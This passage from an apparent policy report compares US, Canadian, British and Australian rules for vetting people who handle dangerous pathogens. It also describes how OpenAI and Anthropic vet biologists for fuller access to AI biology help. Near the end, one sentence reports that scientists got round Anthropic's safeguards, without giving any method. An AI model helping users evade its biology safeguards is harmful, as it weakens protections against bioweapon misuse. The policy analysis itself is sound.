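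Prosecutors successfully used export, transport and fraud law against Butler, as they had against Larry Wayne Harris eight years earlier, although Butler was a respected specialist with a good reason to have plague bacteria. The court did not convict him of breaking the rules on registration or inventories. The regulations under the 2002 Act were only just coming into force when he made his report.

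It is hard to say whether the case made laboratories more secure. Scientists did learn from it that the government would take missing vials seriously, and that a person who reports a loss may have investigators go through his tax returns and contracts. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the Attorney General that the case might discourage scientists from research on bioterrorism. In 2024 the programme attributed eight losses to poor records, an explanation similar to Butler's first one, and it needs scientists to keep reporting such losses.

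The worry has returned. KFF Health News' *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) describes an increase in arrests and public condemnation of federal scientists who study viruses, during one of the worst Ebola epidemics on record.

### What the rules cost research

The fifth premise is that legitimate users can bear the burden. The best-known attempt to measure that burden is a study by Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2010. They collected papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, counted the papers and their authors, mapped which organisations published together, and compared output with research funding. For comparison, they tracked authors who worked on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*,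 a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

By most measures the field grew. More people published more papers after 2002, new authors arrived faster, and more organisations collaborated. Work with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but shrank for the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. No small group of large institutions became gatekeepers, although the researchers had expected this. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen among the *Klebsiella* researchers.

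The cost of select agent research per published paper rose roughly two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act have measurable impacts on scientific research*. For anthrax, Casman said in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards.

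The laws should not be blamed for the whole fall. Graber explains in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the Bush administration increased funding for this research at about the same time as the laws added procedures to it. A field that suddenly receives far more money will usually produce fewer papers per dollar for some years, because laboratories have to build, hire and train before they can publish. Some of the money presumably went into vaccines and drugs, which may yield a product but few papers. The *Klebsiella* comparison can't separate the effects of the funding from those of the laws unless research on that bacterium received a similar increase, and it had no anthrax letters to prompt one. Two pathogens are also a small sample from a list of more than 60 entries.

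The study gives good evidence that research became more expensive per paper, but only weak evidence about how much of the increase came from the rules. It also counts against the prediction that regulation would drive scientists out of the field, although the same rules might have shrunk the field if funding had stayed flat.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005. Over 20 per cent said the regulations were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent had spent research funds on the required security upgrades. Those were the programme's first years, when many laboratories had to install locks and write plans for the first time, so the burden may since have eased. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts an argument by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, who worried that if the rules slowed work on vaccines and treatments,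 they could leave society more vulnerable to the diseases they were meant to guard against. Morse reviewed the literature on whether the rules had stifled research and found it contradictory.

### Laboratories that leave and laboratories that wait

The number of registered entities fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and 105 withdrew over that period. To withdraw, a laboratory must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered entity. Having fewer collections to guard could be a benefit, and the paperwork may have given laboratories a good reason to get rid of any old ones they kept only out of habit.

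Withdrawals might also mean that the rules are driving useful research away. The three entities that left in 2024 said they no longer needed to work with select agents, but a laboratory that had dropped a line of research because of the regulatory burden could say the same. Nobody has counted the projects that scientists never proposed because of the rules, but one former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that most researchers avoid select agents because of the regulations, and recalled a professor of infectious diseases who had given her that reason.

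Newcomers can wait years for approval. In 2024 the programme had 15 applications for new registrations to consider, only three of which it had received that year. Officials approved seven, including one submitted in 2019. Applicants withdrew two others, from 2019 and 2022, and six were still under review at the end of the year. A senior official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers expected to wait a year.

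The published figures do not separate delays caused by the government from those caused by applicants, who may apply before their building is finished or take months to correct what inspectors found. Either way, a scientist who wants to respond to a new outbreak cannot register and start work immediately. The fifth premise therefore holds better for established laboratories, which have already paid for the locks and learned the procedures, than for a small team that wants to enter the field.

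### Whether the programme works

Anderson-Samways and Acharya judged the programme's overall effect positive, partly because of the ten suspensions and revocations, which they thought a reasonably high number for a programme with about 300 registered entities. They inferred that laboratories would take more risks without the programme. The three former CDC officials they interviewed all considered registration effective. One said that some applicants never win approval. Another recalled that every maximum-containment laboratory where she knew of serious problems had been shut down.

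The three interviewees knew the system well, and one now worked in a laboratory that it inspects. But all three had also worked with the programme for the CDC, and three people are too few to represent the hundreds of laboratories it regulates. Anderson-Samways and Acharya are open about the basis of their judgements, which they say they drew from the evidence they could find in the time available.

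Their account of the world without the programme is also accurate only for the years before the 1996 law. They write that there were no national regulations on the use of select agents before the programme, and two interviewees had the impression that nothing controlled transfers either. But the system of registered transfers was already several years old by 2003, when the programme began in its present form, so the later rules deserve credit only for what they added.

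The suspensions show that inspectors found serious violations and stopped the work. It is hard to tell how much harm this prevented without knowing what those laboratories would have done otherwise and whether their own safety committees would have stepped in. The Texas A&M case is some evidence that the committees would not have.

Refused experiments are more persuasive evidence, because each was something a scientist had asked to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, citing Smith and colleagues (2023), report that the CDC received 113 requests about possible restricted experiments between 2014 and 2021. Twenty met the definition, and officials refused eight of those because the experiments could have compromised the control of a human disease. The rules plainly changed what happened in those eight cases, but no one can say whether any of the experiments would have led to an accident or an attack.

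The programme reports that since 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the general public. This is a good record, and it is some evidence of protection against accidents, since laboratories handle these agents every day and have many chances to fail. It is much weaker evidence of protection against deliberate attacks. Suppose that, without the programme, someone would use a laboratory's pathogens in an attack once every 20 years on average. The chance of 20 years without an attack would still be about 37 per cent, so such a period would be less than three times as likely under a perfect programme as under a useless one.

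A proper test of the rules would need a control group, such as similar laboratories that handled the same agents without them. The law applies to everyone in the country, so no such group exists. Unregistered laboratories are a poor substitute because they do different work. Comparing the years before and after 2003 does not help much, because funding, technology and public alarm changed at the same time.

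Without such a test, GAO examined whether the programme has the features that good oversight of rare disasters should have. Its 2017 report found that the programme fell short on some of them. The CDC and the agriculture department regulate laboratories of their own, and the programme had not assessed whether its safeguards against this conflict of interest worked. It also lacked some of the staff and training it needed. The departments agreed with all 11 of GAO's recommendations. These shortcomings are reasons to expect some failures to go unnoticed, though they do not show how many.

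One benefit can be established without a control group. The programme now keeps a national database of every registered entity, the agents it may hold and the people approved to handle them. The FBI had no such database in 2001. If someone posted anthrax tomorrow, investigators could start from that list, though the source might still be a forgotten vial in an unregistered storeroom or bacteria wrongly recorded as dead.

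## How other countries vet people who handle dangerous pathogens

Canada licenses work with far more pathogens than are on the American list, but it vets only the people who have access to the most sensitive ones. Britain also keeps a list, but it issues no clearances for access to the pathogens on it. Instead, police can ask a laboratory who has access, and a minister can order the laboratory to keep a particular person out. These choices matter because the argument for vetting access to AI help with biology assumes that the danger lies in an identifiable set of things and that a gatekeeper can tell in advance whom to refuse.

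### Canada's licences by risk

Before 2009 the Canadian government oversaw only laboratories that imported pathogens, so it had limited power to check on anyone who got them within Canada. That year Parliament passed the *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act*, whose main provisions took effect in December 2015. Unless an exemption applies, nobody may knowingly possess, make, store, transfer or import a human pathogen or toxin without a licence from the health minister.

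The Act sorts pathogens by what they do to people:

- Risk Group 2 pathogens can cause serious disease but are unlikely to, and treatment exists.
- Risk Group 3 pathogens are likely to cause serious disease but unlikely to spread, and treatment usually exists.
- Risk Group 4 pathogens are likely to cause serious disease and to spread, and treatment usually does not exist.

A public registry lists the group of each pathogen that officials have classified. Working with a microbe that isn't in the registry, or with a synthetic version of it, still requires a licence if the microbe fits one of the three descriptions. The Act also bans all work with pathogens on a separate schedule, which lists only the smallpox virus. A person who knowingly breaks that ban can go to prison for 14 years.

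Toxins used to be an exception to this approach. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Forward Regulatory Plan 2024-2026* noted that the law covered only listed toxins, of which there were then 35, all from bacteria. In March 2026 Parliament extended the definition to unlisted toxins that pose at least a moderate risk to health. The Canadian definition still covers only substances that come from micro-organisms, so it excludes ricin, which comes from a plant and is a select agent in the United States.

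Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), licences are shorter for more dangerous pathogens, lasting up to five years for Risk Group 2, three for most of Risk Group 3 and one for Risk Group 4. An applicant who intends to do research must first write a plan for managing safety and security risks. Since March 2026, the licence holder's representative and the biological safety officer, who oversees compliance, have both had to live in Canada.

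The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* counted 986 licences, 916 of them for Risk Group 2. The total is more than four times the number of registered entities in the United States in 2024, though Canada has about a ninth of the population. Only 439 people held a Canadian security clearance for pathogens, about a twentieth of the number approved in the United States. The comparison is rough because the years differ and one organisation may hold several licences, but the two systems clearly differ in design, with Canada supervising many laboratories lightly and investigating few individuals.

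Canada's Parliament intended to require security clearances only for work with the higher risk groups. A committee considered an amendment to do this in 2009. According to the committee's record on openparliament.ca, laboratories did not want clearances for Risk Group 2 work, and the government had agreed from the beginning.

### How a licence reaches an engineered pathogen

Suppose a laboratory licensed only for Risk Group 2 plans to alter a mild virus so that it spreads more easily. The altered virus isn't on any list because nobody has made it. Canadian law covers it in three steps.

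1. The researcher must tell the licence holder and the biological safety officer in writing. The same duty applies if she means to make a pathogen more virulent or more resistant to treatment, or a toxin more poisonous.
2. The laboratory must work out which risk group the altered virus would belong to. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *ePATHogen*, a database of classifications, warns that a modification may change the group. The laboratory sends its assessment to the agency, which confirms or corrects the classification, as the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Pathogen Risk Assessment Guideline* explains.
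3. If the virus would belong in Risk Group 3, the existing licence does not cover it. The Act treats making a pathogen as an activity that needs a licence, so the laboratory must have the minister vary its licence first. Anyone who knowingly goes ahead without permission risks five years in prison.

The select agent rules would not cover this change to an unlisted virus. The White House's 2026 policy might, but only at an institution that took federal money. The Canadian licence applies regardless of who funds the work.

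Anderson-Samways and Acharya considered Canada's system particularly good at dealing with engineered pathogens, though far from perfect. They recommended that AI regulation likewise combine lists of known dangers with risk assessments. Their judgment is based mainly on the design of Canada's rules, which does not show that the country has prevented more accidents or attacks. They also acknowledged that informed experts will disagree about the danger of a pathogen that does not yet exist.

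That disagreement matters because the first notice stays inside the laboratory. If the researcher and her safety officer wrongly conclude that the altered virus would remain in Risk Group 2, the government may not hear of it until something goes wrong. A list of regulated agents can have gaps, but a regulator who works from assessments instead depends on the honesty and foresight of the people who write them.

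Licensing by risk also makes the criminal law less certain. To convict someone over a pathogen in the registry, prosecutors must prove that the person could reasonably have consulted the registry and that it named the pathogen and its group. For an unlisted pathogen, they would have to persuade a court on scientific grounds that it belonged in one of the groups. Because the accused must have acted knowingly, scientists have some protection from conviction for honest mistakes.

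Officials can at least correct a classification quickly, because the minister may update the registry without the formal procedure for making regulations. The latest American revision, by contrast, took nearly five years. If the minister's update makes someone's holdings unlawful, that person has 30 days to dispose of them, transfer them or obtain a licence.

Critics of Canada's horsepox experiment feared what others could learn from the work. Risk groups would not have addressed this concern, because a risk group describes only what an organism can do.

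### Canada's security clearance

In Canada, a licence covers an organisation's work, but a scientist also needs a personal clearance for unescorted access to security sensitive biological agents. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity* FAQ page defines these as Risk Group 3 and 4 pathogens, and certain toxins, that also appear on the Australia Group's export control list.

Canada therefore bases licensing on a pathogen's risk, but requires clearance only for people who handle listed pathogens. A new pathogen with no relative on the export list would need a licence, but the people handling it would not need clearance. In an emergency, the minister can close that gap with an interim order, which lapses after 90 days unless the cabinet approves it, and after a year even with approval.

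To apply, the scientist supplies five years of addresses, jobs and studies, her fingerprints, and details about her spouse or partner. A licensed laboratory must endorse her need for access. The government then checks criminal records, her credit history, and police files and intelligence. It also obtains an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. In its *Service standards for sending out an acknowledgement letter*, the Public Health Agency of Canada promises a decision within 80 business days, about four months, if the application is complete and nothing adverse turns up.

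The main difference from the FBI check comes at the decision. Under the *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations*, no category of person is barred automatically. The minister must issue the clearance unless the applicant poses an undue risk, after weighing such matters as:

- how serious any conviction was, how long ago it happened and in what circumstances;
- any known or suspected tie to terrorism, organised crime or the criminal use of pathogens, including ties through an associate;
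- whether somebody could pressure the applicant into helping them;
- false statements in the application;
- an earlier suspension or revocation, or a refusal by another country and the reason for it.

A tax fraud conviction from twenty years ago could permanently bar an applicant in the United States, but the Canadian minister could decide that it no longer mattered. An Iranian scientist on a temporary visa, whom American law excludes, may apply in Canada. This flexibility also makes the result harder to predict and means that a suspicion about a friend or relative may count against an applicant. Canada also runs the credit check that the American biosecurity advisers declined to recommend for general use.

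A Canadian clearance lasts up to five years, and the minister may set a shorter term for someone who seems a greater risk. The holder must report any criminal conviction. A laboratory that bars a cleared person must tell the minister, who may suspend the clearance, so colleagues' observations can affect the person's access across the country. A person whom the minister has refused clearance may not enter the restricted area, even with an escort. Anyone else without clearance needs an escort, who may supervise only one person at a time and must stay in the same room.

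A refused applicant receives written reasons and has 30 days to ask for reconsideration. She can argue her case, but the same minister decides again. A laboratory contesting the loss of its licence has more protection because it can have three experts, one of whom it chooses, review the decision before the minister makes a final ruling.

Asking applicants more questions might not make Canada's clearance better at finding dangerous people. In 2023 the Public Health Agency of Canada asked laboratories and others how to strengthen the rules, and 84 individuals and organisations replied. According to the agency's report *What we heard*, most did not know what further information from applicants would reduce the threat from insiders. One suggested interviews like those some American laboratories use to assess suitability. Several opposed screening more people because the clearance already caused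 delays.

### Britain's power to exclude, and Australia's top tier

Britain passed its law seven weeks after the USA PATRIOT Act. Part 7 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* requires laboratory managers to notify the government of their stocks of listed pathogens and toxins and to meet any reasonable security requirements the police impose. According to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes*, the original list named the agents that could pose the greatest risk to human life if terrorists misused them. A minister can change the list by order. The Home Office's *Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2007) extended the controls to animal pathogens.

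The list includes dengue virus, which is not a select agent in the United States. One entry covers pandemic strains of influenza, so applying this list can also require some judgement about what a virus does. According to University of York guidance for staff, the duty to notify covers relevant genetic material and stocks in storage, with exceptions for small amounts of some toxins.

Under Britain's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, a police officer of at least the rank of inspector can require a laboratory that holds dangerous substances to name the people who have access. The police can then compare those names with what they already know. The Act does not require scientists to have a clearance, but section 64 lets a minister direct the laboratory to keep a named person away from the substances or from part of the building. According to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security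 Act 2001 Explanatory Notes*, the minister can do this only where national security makes it necessary.

Under this arrangement, most scientists don't have to fill in a form or wait for a certificate, and the government doesn't have to decide whether thousands of ordinary people are trustworthy. But it works only against people the authorities already have information about. The FBI check has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because American applicants must disclose their own history.

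In the UK, someone whom the minister excludes can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission, a special tribunal outside the minister's department. The UK Parliament's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Bill* devotes a schedule to the commission. American and Canadian applicants must first ask the department or minister that refused them to reconsider.

A British-style rule for AI would let the government order a developer to close a named person's account. Other users would not need vetting, but the developer would still need to know who they were, and an excluded person could try to open another account under a false name. That is harder to do in a laboratory, where the manager would recognise them.

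Australia's National Health Security Act 2007 is closer to the American model. It regulates security-sensitive biological agents in two tiers and requires background checks only for people who handle the top tier, while the FBI checks people who handle any agent on the US list.

### Information as well as materials

Pathogen laws mostly control materials, while an AI model gives its users information. The British Act covers genetic material, but the minister's power to exclude someone applies to dangerous substances and the premises that hold them. A person barred from a laboratory could still read its published papers or advise a former colleague by phone.

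Canada has begun to extend its law to cover remote access and sensitive information. In 2026, Parliament added a line to the preamble of its Act about preventing the theft of sensitive information, and licence holders must now list everyone they allow to access the facility remotely through a computer network. Another new section, which was not in force in July 2026, covers people who do no authorised work with the most sensitive agents. In the Government of Canada's wording, they may not enter the facility, connect to it remotely or obtain "by any means, sensitive information" about those agents, except as regulations allow.

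Read literally, that could cover a chatbot's answer, but its reach will depend on how the regulations define sensitive information. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Forward Regulatory Plan 2025 to 2027* set a target of spring 2026 for publishing draft amendments to the regulations. In May, the agency told laboratories in *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) that some of the changes could not take effect until regulations were in place.

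The definition may be narrow. The preamble is about theft, which suggests it will cover a laboratory's own secrets rather than general knowledge of biology. The agency's 2023 questionnaire listed inventories, building designs, computer systems and the records of people with clearances as examples. When the agency asked what needed the strongest protection from hackers, respondents most often chose the systems that control entry, with 66 of 387 selections. Research results that could be misused received 44 and genetic sequences of concern 42. But the agency said these last two were generally thought most likely to need more protection, so it may want a broader definition than the laboratories do.

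Some respondents proposed something close to trusted access, in which scientists would publish the results of high-risk research but release the detailed methods only to readers with a security clearance. A journal or laboratory could do this for a method known only to its authors. It would be much harder for an AI developer, because its model can combine published facts into advice that no single paper contains.

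Even under a broad definition, the Canadian section would cover only information about prescribed agents, so it might not apply to a user who asked for general laboratory help and named no pathogen.

Export controls come closer to covering AI help. Members of the Australia Group restrict exports of certain pathogens and equipment, along with some related technology and software. But they generally exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. The controls also apply to transfers across borders, so they would not ordinarily affect a Canadian developer answering a Canadian user.

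### Clearances that stop at the border

A Canadian clearance is valid at any licensed laboratory in Canada that endorses its holder, and several laboratories may endorse the same person at once. It does not replace the FBI check. Canada does not treat foreign approvals as equivalent to its own, although they may support an application. Other Canadian government clearances are not enough either. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that staff who worked with sensitive pathogens needed the separate clearance as well as ordinary government screening.

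A refusal in one country may affect an application in another more than an approval would. The Canadian minister must consider whether another country has refused, suspended or revoked an equivalent clearance, and why. A scientist refused in the United States solely for her nationality would therefore have a good argument that the refusal should not count against her. The Canadian Act allows the minister to share personal information with foreign governments for limited purposes, such as averting a serious and imminent danger, but it creates no common register of approved or refused people.

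Applicants from countries without a vetting system have no earlier approval to show. Canada requires foreign nationals to submit a curriculum vitae and police record checks from every jurisdiction where they have lived in the past five years, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity* page on clearances. Applicants are exempt from providing checks from jurisdictions that do not issue them, so the minister may know least about people from the places with the weakest records. Canadians who have spent more than 90 days abroad on private travel or non-government business must also supply foreign checks.

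The United States also has difficulty vetting foreign nationals. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report of the Working Group on Strengthening the Biosecurity* (2009) recommended that the government improve the FBI check to vet them better.

A scientist who works only in a country without a vetting law may never be checked. A Canadian laboratory that sends her a pathogen must take reasonable care to satisfy itself that she will follow her country's safety and security standards. If her country has no such standards, the laboratory has to do very little to meet this duty, and the main safeguard is whatever export permit the shipment needs.

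An AI company could not vet users in many countries by asking each of them for a government clearance to handle pathogens. Few Canadian biologists have one, and the British 2001 Act does not create one. The company would have to compare an FBI approval, a Canadian judgement about undue risk and the absence of a British exclusion order, which do not establish the same thing.

| | United States | Canada | Britain |
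|---|---|---|---|
| What the law controls | Listed agents and toxins | Human pathogens in Risk Groups 2 to 4, listed or not, and toxins from micro-organisms | Listed pathogens and toxins |
| Whom the government vets | Everyone with access to a listed agent | People with unescorted access to security sensitive agents | People whose names the police request |
| Who decides | CDC or APHIS, on the FBI's finding | Health minister | Secretary of State |
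| How often | At least every three years | At least every five years | No fixed interval |
| First appeal | To the department, within 180 days | To the minister, within 30 days | To the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission |
| Vetting for information alone | No | Enacted in 2026 but not in force in July | No |
| Effect of approval abroad | Does not replace the FBI check | May support an application | No clearance for it to replace |

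## What AI companies now require of biologists who want fuller access

AI companies cannot simply adopt an existing government clearance, so OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own rules for deciding which biologists get fuller help. OpenAI asks organisations to apply, describe their research and promise that they supervise their own people. It also uses its contract to try to create a supervisor on the user's side, comparable to a registered laboratory. Anthropic vets life scientists through a programme it developed with the US government.

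### What a biologist gets without approval

More people need approval when the ordinary models refuse more biology requests. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a classifier, a smaller AI system, detects requests involving restricted biology and sends them to Claude Opus 5, which answers them but is less capable in biology.

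Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities they could find nowhere else. The company could have waited for a more precise classifier, but that would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and in its tests diversions to Opus 5 fell by about 85 per cent. Most questions about symptoms, test results and textbook biology then reached Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepted that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

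Those subjects include much of ordinary medicine. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Such a project is hard for a classifier to distinguish from an attempt to make a poison using the request alone, so the company wants to know who is asking.

Proving that one is a scientist does not lift the restriction. In August Anthropic offered a plan to heads of academic and non-profit laboratories, whom it verifies, but biologists and chemists on the plan could use only Opus models.

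OpenAI's ordinary users face similar obstacles. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of trouble for researchers doing beneficial work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan complains that the company's model refuses research questions from a personal account. The virologist's university has no institutional account for seeking approval. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but other scientists who work alone or for small institutions will probably face it too, because OpenAI mainly approves organisations.

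### OpenAI's four programmes

OpenAI runs four programmes for biologists who need more than the public gets.

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission fits the research they propose | OpenAI's general models, for the biological work described in the application |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
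| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business contract, and laboratories at US universities | Models built for life sciences research, in two tiers |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams anywhere that are building defences against disease; selected US government and allied bodies may also request GPT-Rosalind | GPT-Rosalind, free for the teams OpenAI sponsors |

OpenAI is most explicit about what it still refuses in the Special Access Program. Its models still block answers associated with making weapons or with other acute risks, and the company continues to monitor approved users for abuse. An institution has to ask its account representative for an application, which favours existing customers. For Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI lists the kinds of work it may approve but not the answers it will still withhold, so a virologist can't tell before applying whether approval would get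 her the answers she needs.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would admit organisations that worked to improve human health, did legitimate research and had strong security. By late 2026 the programme had two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for work at the frontier of biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation approved for Discovery must pass a further review to use the Research tier.

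OpenAI gives Research users its most capable biology models but monitors them less strictly than Discovery users, because it reviews Research organisations more deeply. Under the select agent rules, by contrast, a laboratory with Tier 1 agents has to watch its staff more closely than one without. OpenAI's approach is sensible if its review is good at finding untrustworthy organisations. Otherwise, such organisations could use the most capable models under the lightest monitoring.

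An organisation gets access to GPT-Rosalind in four steps:

1. Someone with authority to represent the organisation verifies it and describes the intended research. The form for the original release, OpenAI's *Request access*, also required a check of the applicant's government identity document.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which tier the organisation qualifies for.
3. A verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms and the price, and authorises OpenAI to switch the model on.
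4. The organisation gives the model to particular users. Joining its shared workspace is not enough.

OpenAI therefore decides which organisations to trust and largely leaves them to decide which of their people should have access. The original form required organisations to admit only people with a defined need and to remove them promptly when that need ended. GPT-6 Rosalind Research is an exception, because both the organisation and the individual user need Research approval. Approval covers only the laboratory or workspace that obtained it, so a university email address does not give colleagues elsewhere in the university access. An approved organisation may not offer the model to outsiders through its own product.

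Rosalind Biodefense followed in May 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes support for work such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. OpenAI also gave GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and was responding to an Ebola outbreak. The programme accepts qualified applicants from any country, so the virologist in Taiwan might be accepted with a suitable defensive project.

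OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants who is involved, what they will do, and when and where. The form also has sections on biosecurity and on who will have access. It asks teams to share their findings early and as widely as possible. Sharing serves public health, but it also means results obtained with a restricted model will reach people OpenAI has not vetted.

### The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research

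OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* includes the contract that an approved organisation must accept, so readers can compare the organisation's duties line by line with those of a registered laboratory.

The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable tie to the organisation and authority to apply on its behalf. Checking this authority would probably have stopped Larry Wayne Harris, whose employer had not authorised his order for plague bacteria.

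An organisation can apply without an existing account, so the Taiwanese university could apparently apply. But someone authorised to sign for the university would have to accept the contract, and a single virologist may struggle to persuade an administrator to do that.

The customer may use the models only for the activities in its approved application, and must tell OpenAI about material changes to the information it gave there. OpenAI's examples of such activities range from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory paperwork, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means examining a biology company before investing in it. These categories are far broader than the entries in a laboratory's registration.

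Under the contract, the customer also warrants that it has misconduct policies and reporting channels, such as an anonymous hotline. It must have basic controls on insiders, which it also warrants, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks "where appropriate". It must also have a named lead who watches for insider threats, responds to them and oversees use of the programme.

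The named lead resembles a laboratory's responsible official, but the contract does not require the lead to pass any check or to have the authority to overrule a senior scientist. The lead may know the users well and notice when one of them is in trouble, which OpenAI cannot do. OpenAI can ask for documents, but it relies largely on the customer's word that the lead exists and does the job.

A customer that suspects misuse, unauthorised access or any breach of the terms must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. This duty is wider than a laboratory's duty to report a theft, loss or release, because suspicion alone is enough to require a report. But both duties depend on organisations reporting evidence against themselves, which Texas A&M University failed to do.

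OpenAI may respond with any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspending or ending access without a refund, demanding more documents or adding conditions. If someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the customer must cover the cost. The clause sets no upper limit on this amount, unlike the civil fines under the select agent rules. In principle, this gives a university a strong reason to supervise its users, but it might also lead the university's lawyers to advise against signing.

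| | Select agent rules | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets approval | The laboratory, and each person with access | The organisation |
| Check on individual users | FBI search of criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records | Background checks by the organisation, where appropriate |
| Permitted work | Named agents, work and rooms; officials approve changes first | Uses in the approved application; the customer reports material changes |
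| Person in charge | Responsible official, who must pass the FBI check | Named lead for insider threats and oversight |
| What the organisation must report | Theft, loss or release, immediately | Suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access or breach of terms, within 24 hours |
| Outside scrutiny | Government inspections, some without warning | Documents that OpenAI requests |
| False statement by an applicant | Up to five years in prison | Material breach of contract |
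| Serious breach by the organisation | Suspension, revocation, civil fines or prosecution | Suspension or termination without refund; cost of third parties' claims |
| Changes to the rules | The departments publish proposals and answer comments | OpenAI gives reasonable notice, which can be a post on its website |

The contract does not give OpenAI the right to inspect the customer's premises. OpenAI needs inspections less for some purposes, because an AI company can monitor what users ask every day. But monitoring does not show whether the promised background checks took place, or whether the named lead has looked at the list of users since signing the form, and an inspection would help establish both.

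OpenAI can close a loophole far faster than the two departments can revise their list (last row of the table). But a customer accepts a change by continuing to use the programme. A laboratory in the middle of a long project has little choice but to accept, and it has no right to comment before the change is made.

### Anthropic's programme and the government's part in it

Anthropic made exceptions for some users before it had a formal programme. In 2025 it disclosed that it let some users work with models whose answers the classifiers did not restrict. In July 2026 it told applicants for its rare disease research grants that they might be eligible for exemptions if their projects triggered the biology classifiers.

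Anthropic's formal route is the Life Sciences Verification Program. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, explains that approved life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The programme relaxes only the safeguards that affect professional research and development in the life sciences. Anthropic describes its verification programmes as open to vetted individuals as well as organisations, so a scientist's own record may count for more than it does at OpenAI. By late 2026, life scientists could apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

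Approval matters a lot to some biologists. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. The restrictions matter much less for scientists in general. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and the public version, Fable 5.2, 74.6 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. The burden that legitimate users are expected to bear under the fifth premise therefore falls mainly on people who work in the restricted subjects.

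By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse. It is introducing an alternative for companies that do not want their unpublished research on its computers. Automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems, and the customer's staff normally do any human review. Drug companies have good reason to want this privacy, but the arrangement means that an organisation may be the first to judge an alert about one of its own scientists, and it may be tempted to accept an innocent explanation.

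The US government has taken part in deciding who may use Anthropic's models. Anthropic has confirmed that an earlier model, Mythos 5, was under export controls in 2026, and that it restored access for some US organisations after the government approved. Mythos 5 was strong in cybersecurity as well as biology, so the episode is weak evidence of what officials thought about biology. But it shows that the government could limit who used a hosted model without passing a law like those on select agents. In September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad.

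OpenAI's expansion in May had less government direction. President Trump had just postponed an executive order that would have set up a government review of the most powerful models before their release. R&D World observed that OpenAI was therefore setting its own terms for giving government bodies early access in biology.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had got round its safeguards, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the company did not assert that the scientists intended harm. The biology cases did not involve Fable or Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), so they do not test the verification programme, but they suggest that proof of a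 scientific job would not be enough. A reviewer would have learned more by asking what the project was for and who was supervising it.

### Who decides, and who can object

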